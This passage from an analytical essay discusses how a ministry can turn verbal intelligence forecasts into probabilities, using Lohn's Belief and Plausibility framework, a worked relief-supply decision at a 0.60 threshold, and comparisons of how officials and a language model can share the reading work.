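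This risk has been argued for but not measured. A fairly simple remedy is for one named official to sign each number that reaches the minister and have the authority to change it. Pfaff recommends labelling what the AI contributed, keeping audit logs and reviewing cases in which AI judgments led to mistakes. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation that helps build a risk model should not also audit it. So neither the ministry's vendor nor the team that wrote the prompts should decide whether the system passed its tests.

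The CIA says that humans will make the important decisions, which is only partly reassuring. If a rule releases money whenever a probability passes 0.60, the person or model that produces the probability has largely made the decision.

### When the evidence is thin

Some critics object to using a single probability. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that probability represents randomness well but ignorance badly. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is mainly concerned with AI catastrophes, for which there is little direct evidence. In one study, a sceptical group put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group at 0.25.

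Lohn's main example is a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star among six sides, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might answer 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. That answer would leave out how much you don't know, which the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 shows.

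To apply this to expert judgments, Lohn divides certainty into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is C/(C + N). Two invented sources on the ceasefire show why the division matters.

| Source | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
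| Embassy with many informants | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Visitor who spent a day there | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

Both sources give 0.70, but a minister should treat them differently. Analysts already make a similar distinction when they attach "low confidence" to a judgment. Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the event. The experts should answer these questions, because a model that has only the sentence "the ceasefire will probably break down" would have to invent the answers.

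The usual reply is that a decision implies a probability anyway. Suppose it costs €6 million to move relief supplies to the border now, and doing so would avoid €10 million of losses if the ceasefire collapses. Moving them pays on average only if the chance of collapse is above 6/10, or 0.60. A minister who moves the supplies for that reason is treating the chance as higher than 0.60, even if nobody has written a number down. But the minister can't tell from the visitor's Belief of 0.07 and Plausibility of 0.97 which side of 0.60 to choose.

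I think the reply is right about the choice between acting and not acting, but ministers can often wait and find out more instead. The visitor's 0.90 of ignorance is a good reason to wait, and the probability alone would not reveal it. Lohn also concedes that the rules for combining Belief and Plausibility can disagree or produce paradoxes, that analysts have had more practice with probabilities, and that probability may be the best tool. The ministry can therefore use the strength of the evidence to judge whether to wait, and the probability to make the decision.

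### One decision at a threshold of 0.60

The decision about relief supplies shows how much a misreading can cost. At a probability *p*, the expected gain from moving them is (10*p* − 6) million euros.

| Number the minister sees | Probability | Expected gain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A, read faithfully | 0.70 | +€1.0 million | Move the supplies |
| Report A, with a leakage weight of 0.25 | 0.52 | −€0.8 million | Leave them |
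| Model's own forecast after Report A | 0.38 | −€2.2 million | Leave them |
| Average of the three reports | 0.67 | +€0.7 million | Move the supplies |

If the embassy is right, a minister who sees 0.52 gives up an expected gain of €1.0 million without knowing that the embassy's judgment favoured acting. The same misreading would not change the decision on the monitors' funding, where the threshold was 0.20. Misreadings matter most when the threshold lies between the right number and the wrong one.

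The leaked number could also lead to the better choice. If only a third of the events that this embassy calls "probable" happen, moving the supplies loses €2.7 million on average. But in that case the ministry should openly correct the embassy's 0.70, using the embassy's record. The minister also needs to decide beforehand which number the rule applies to. The model's own forecast of 0.38 may be sensible, but a rule written for the experts' judgment should not use it.

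Even a faithful reading of "probably" may not settle this decision, because the US range for the word, 0.55 to 0.80, includes the threshold of 0.60. Suppose the ministry trusts the embassy's judgment, and the embassy is equally likely to have meant 0.55 or 0.80. Acting without asking has an expected gain of €0.75 million. If an official phones the embassy first, the ministry will act only if the answer is 0.80, which raises the expected gain to €1.0 million. The call is worth €250,000, so the software should request one whenever the plausible range for a phrase includes the threshold.

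### Who should produce the number

The ministry can divide the work in three ways. The table shows what happens to Report A in each case if the model misreads it as 0.52.

| Arrangement | What happens to Report A | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model drafts and an official reviews | The official sees 0.52 and approves or changes it | Saves the most reading time | The official may accept a wrong number |
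| An official reads and the model checks | The official records 0.70, sees the model's 0.52, and asks a colleague to settle the difference | Catches mistakes by either reader | Someone must read every forecast |
| The experts supply the number | The embassy writes 0.70 | Nobody has to interpret "probably" | Some authors will refuse, and old reports contain only words |

Suppose the model and the official each misread one forecast in ten. If the model drafts the numbers and the official catches half of its mistakes, five wrong numbers in every hundred will reach the minister. If the official instead reads each forecast before seeing the model's number, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only one forecast in a hundred. When only one of them is wrong, a colleague can review the forecast, provided the two readings differ enough to trigger a check. The real rate of shared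 mistakes would be higher, since a confusing passage is likely to mislead both. Even so, reading first keeps the official's judgment free of the model's influence, which isn't possible once the official has seen the draft.

It is sensible to let the model draft when a mistake would do little harm, such as when sorting an archive or choosing which reports to read first. For a decision like the one about relief supplies, the official should read the report before seeing the model's draft. This adds little work, because few reports in any week will be close to a threshold that matters.

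The ministry should ask the authors for the number whenever it can. An embassy that has already decided a collapse is probable can write 0.70 in a minute and answer Lohn's two questions about the evidence at the same time. Its number may still be overconfident or strategic, but it will be the embassy's own. The model can then check the wording against the number and flag a mismatch, such as "probably" beside 0.40, while the author can still correct it.
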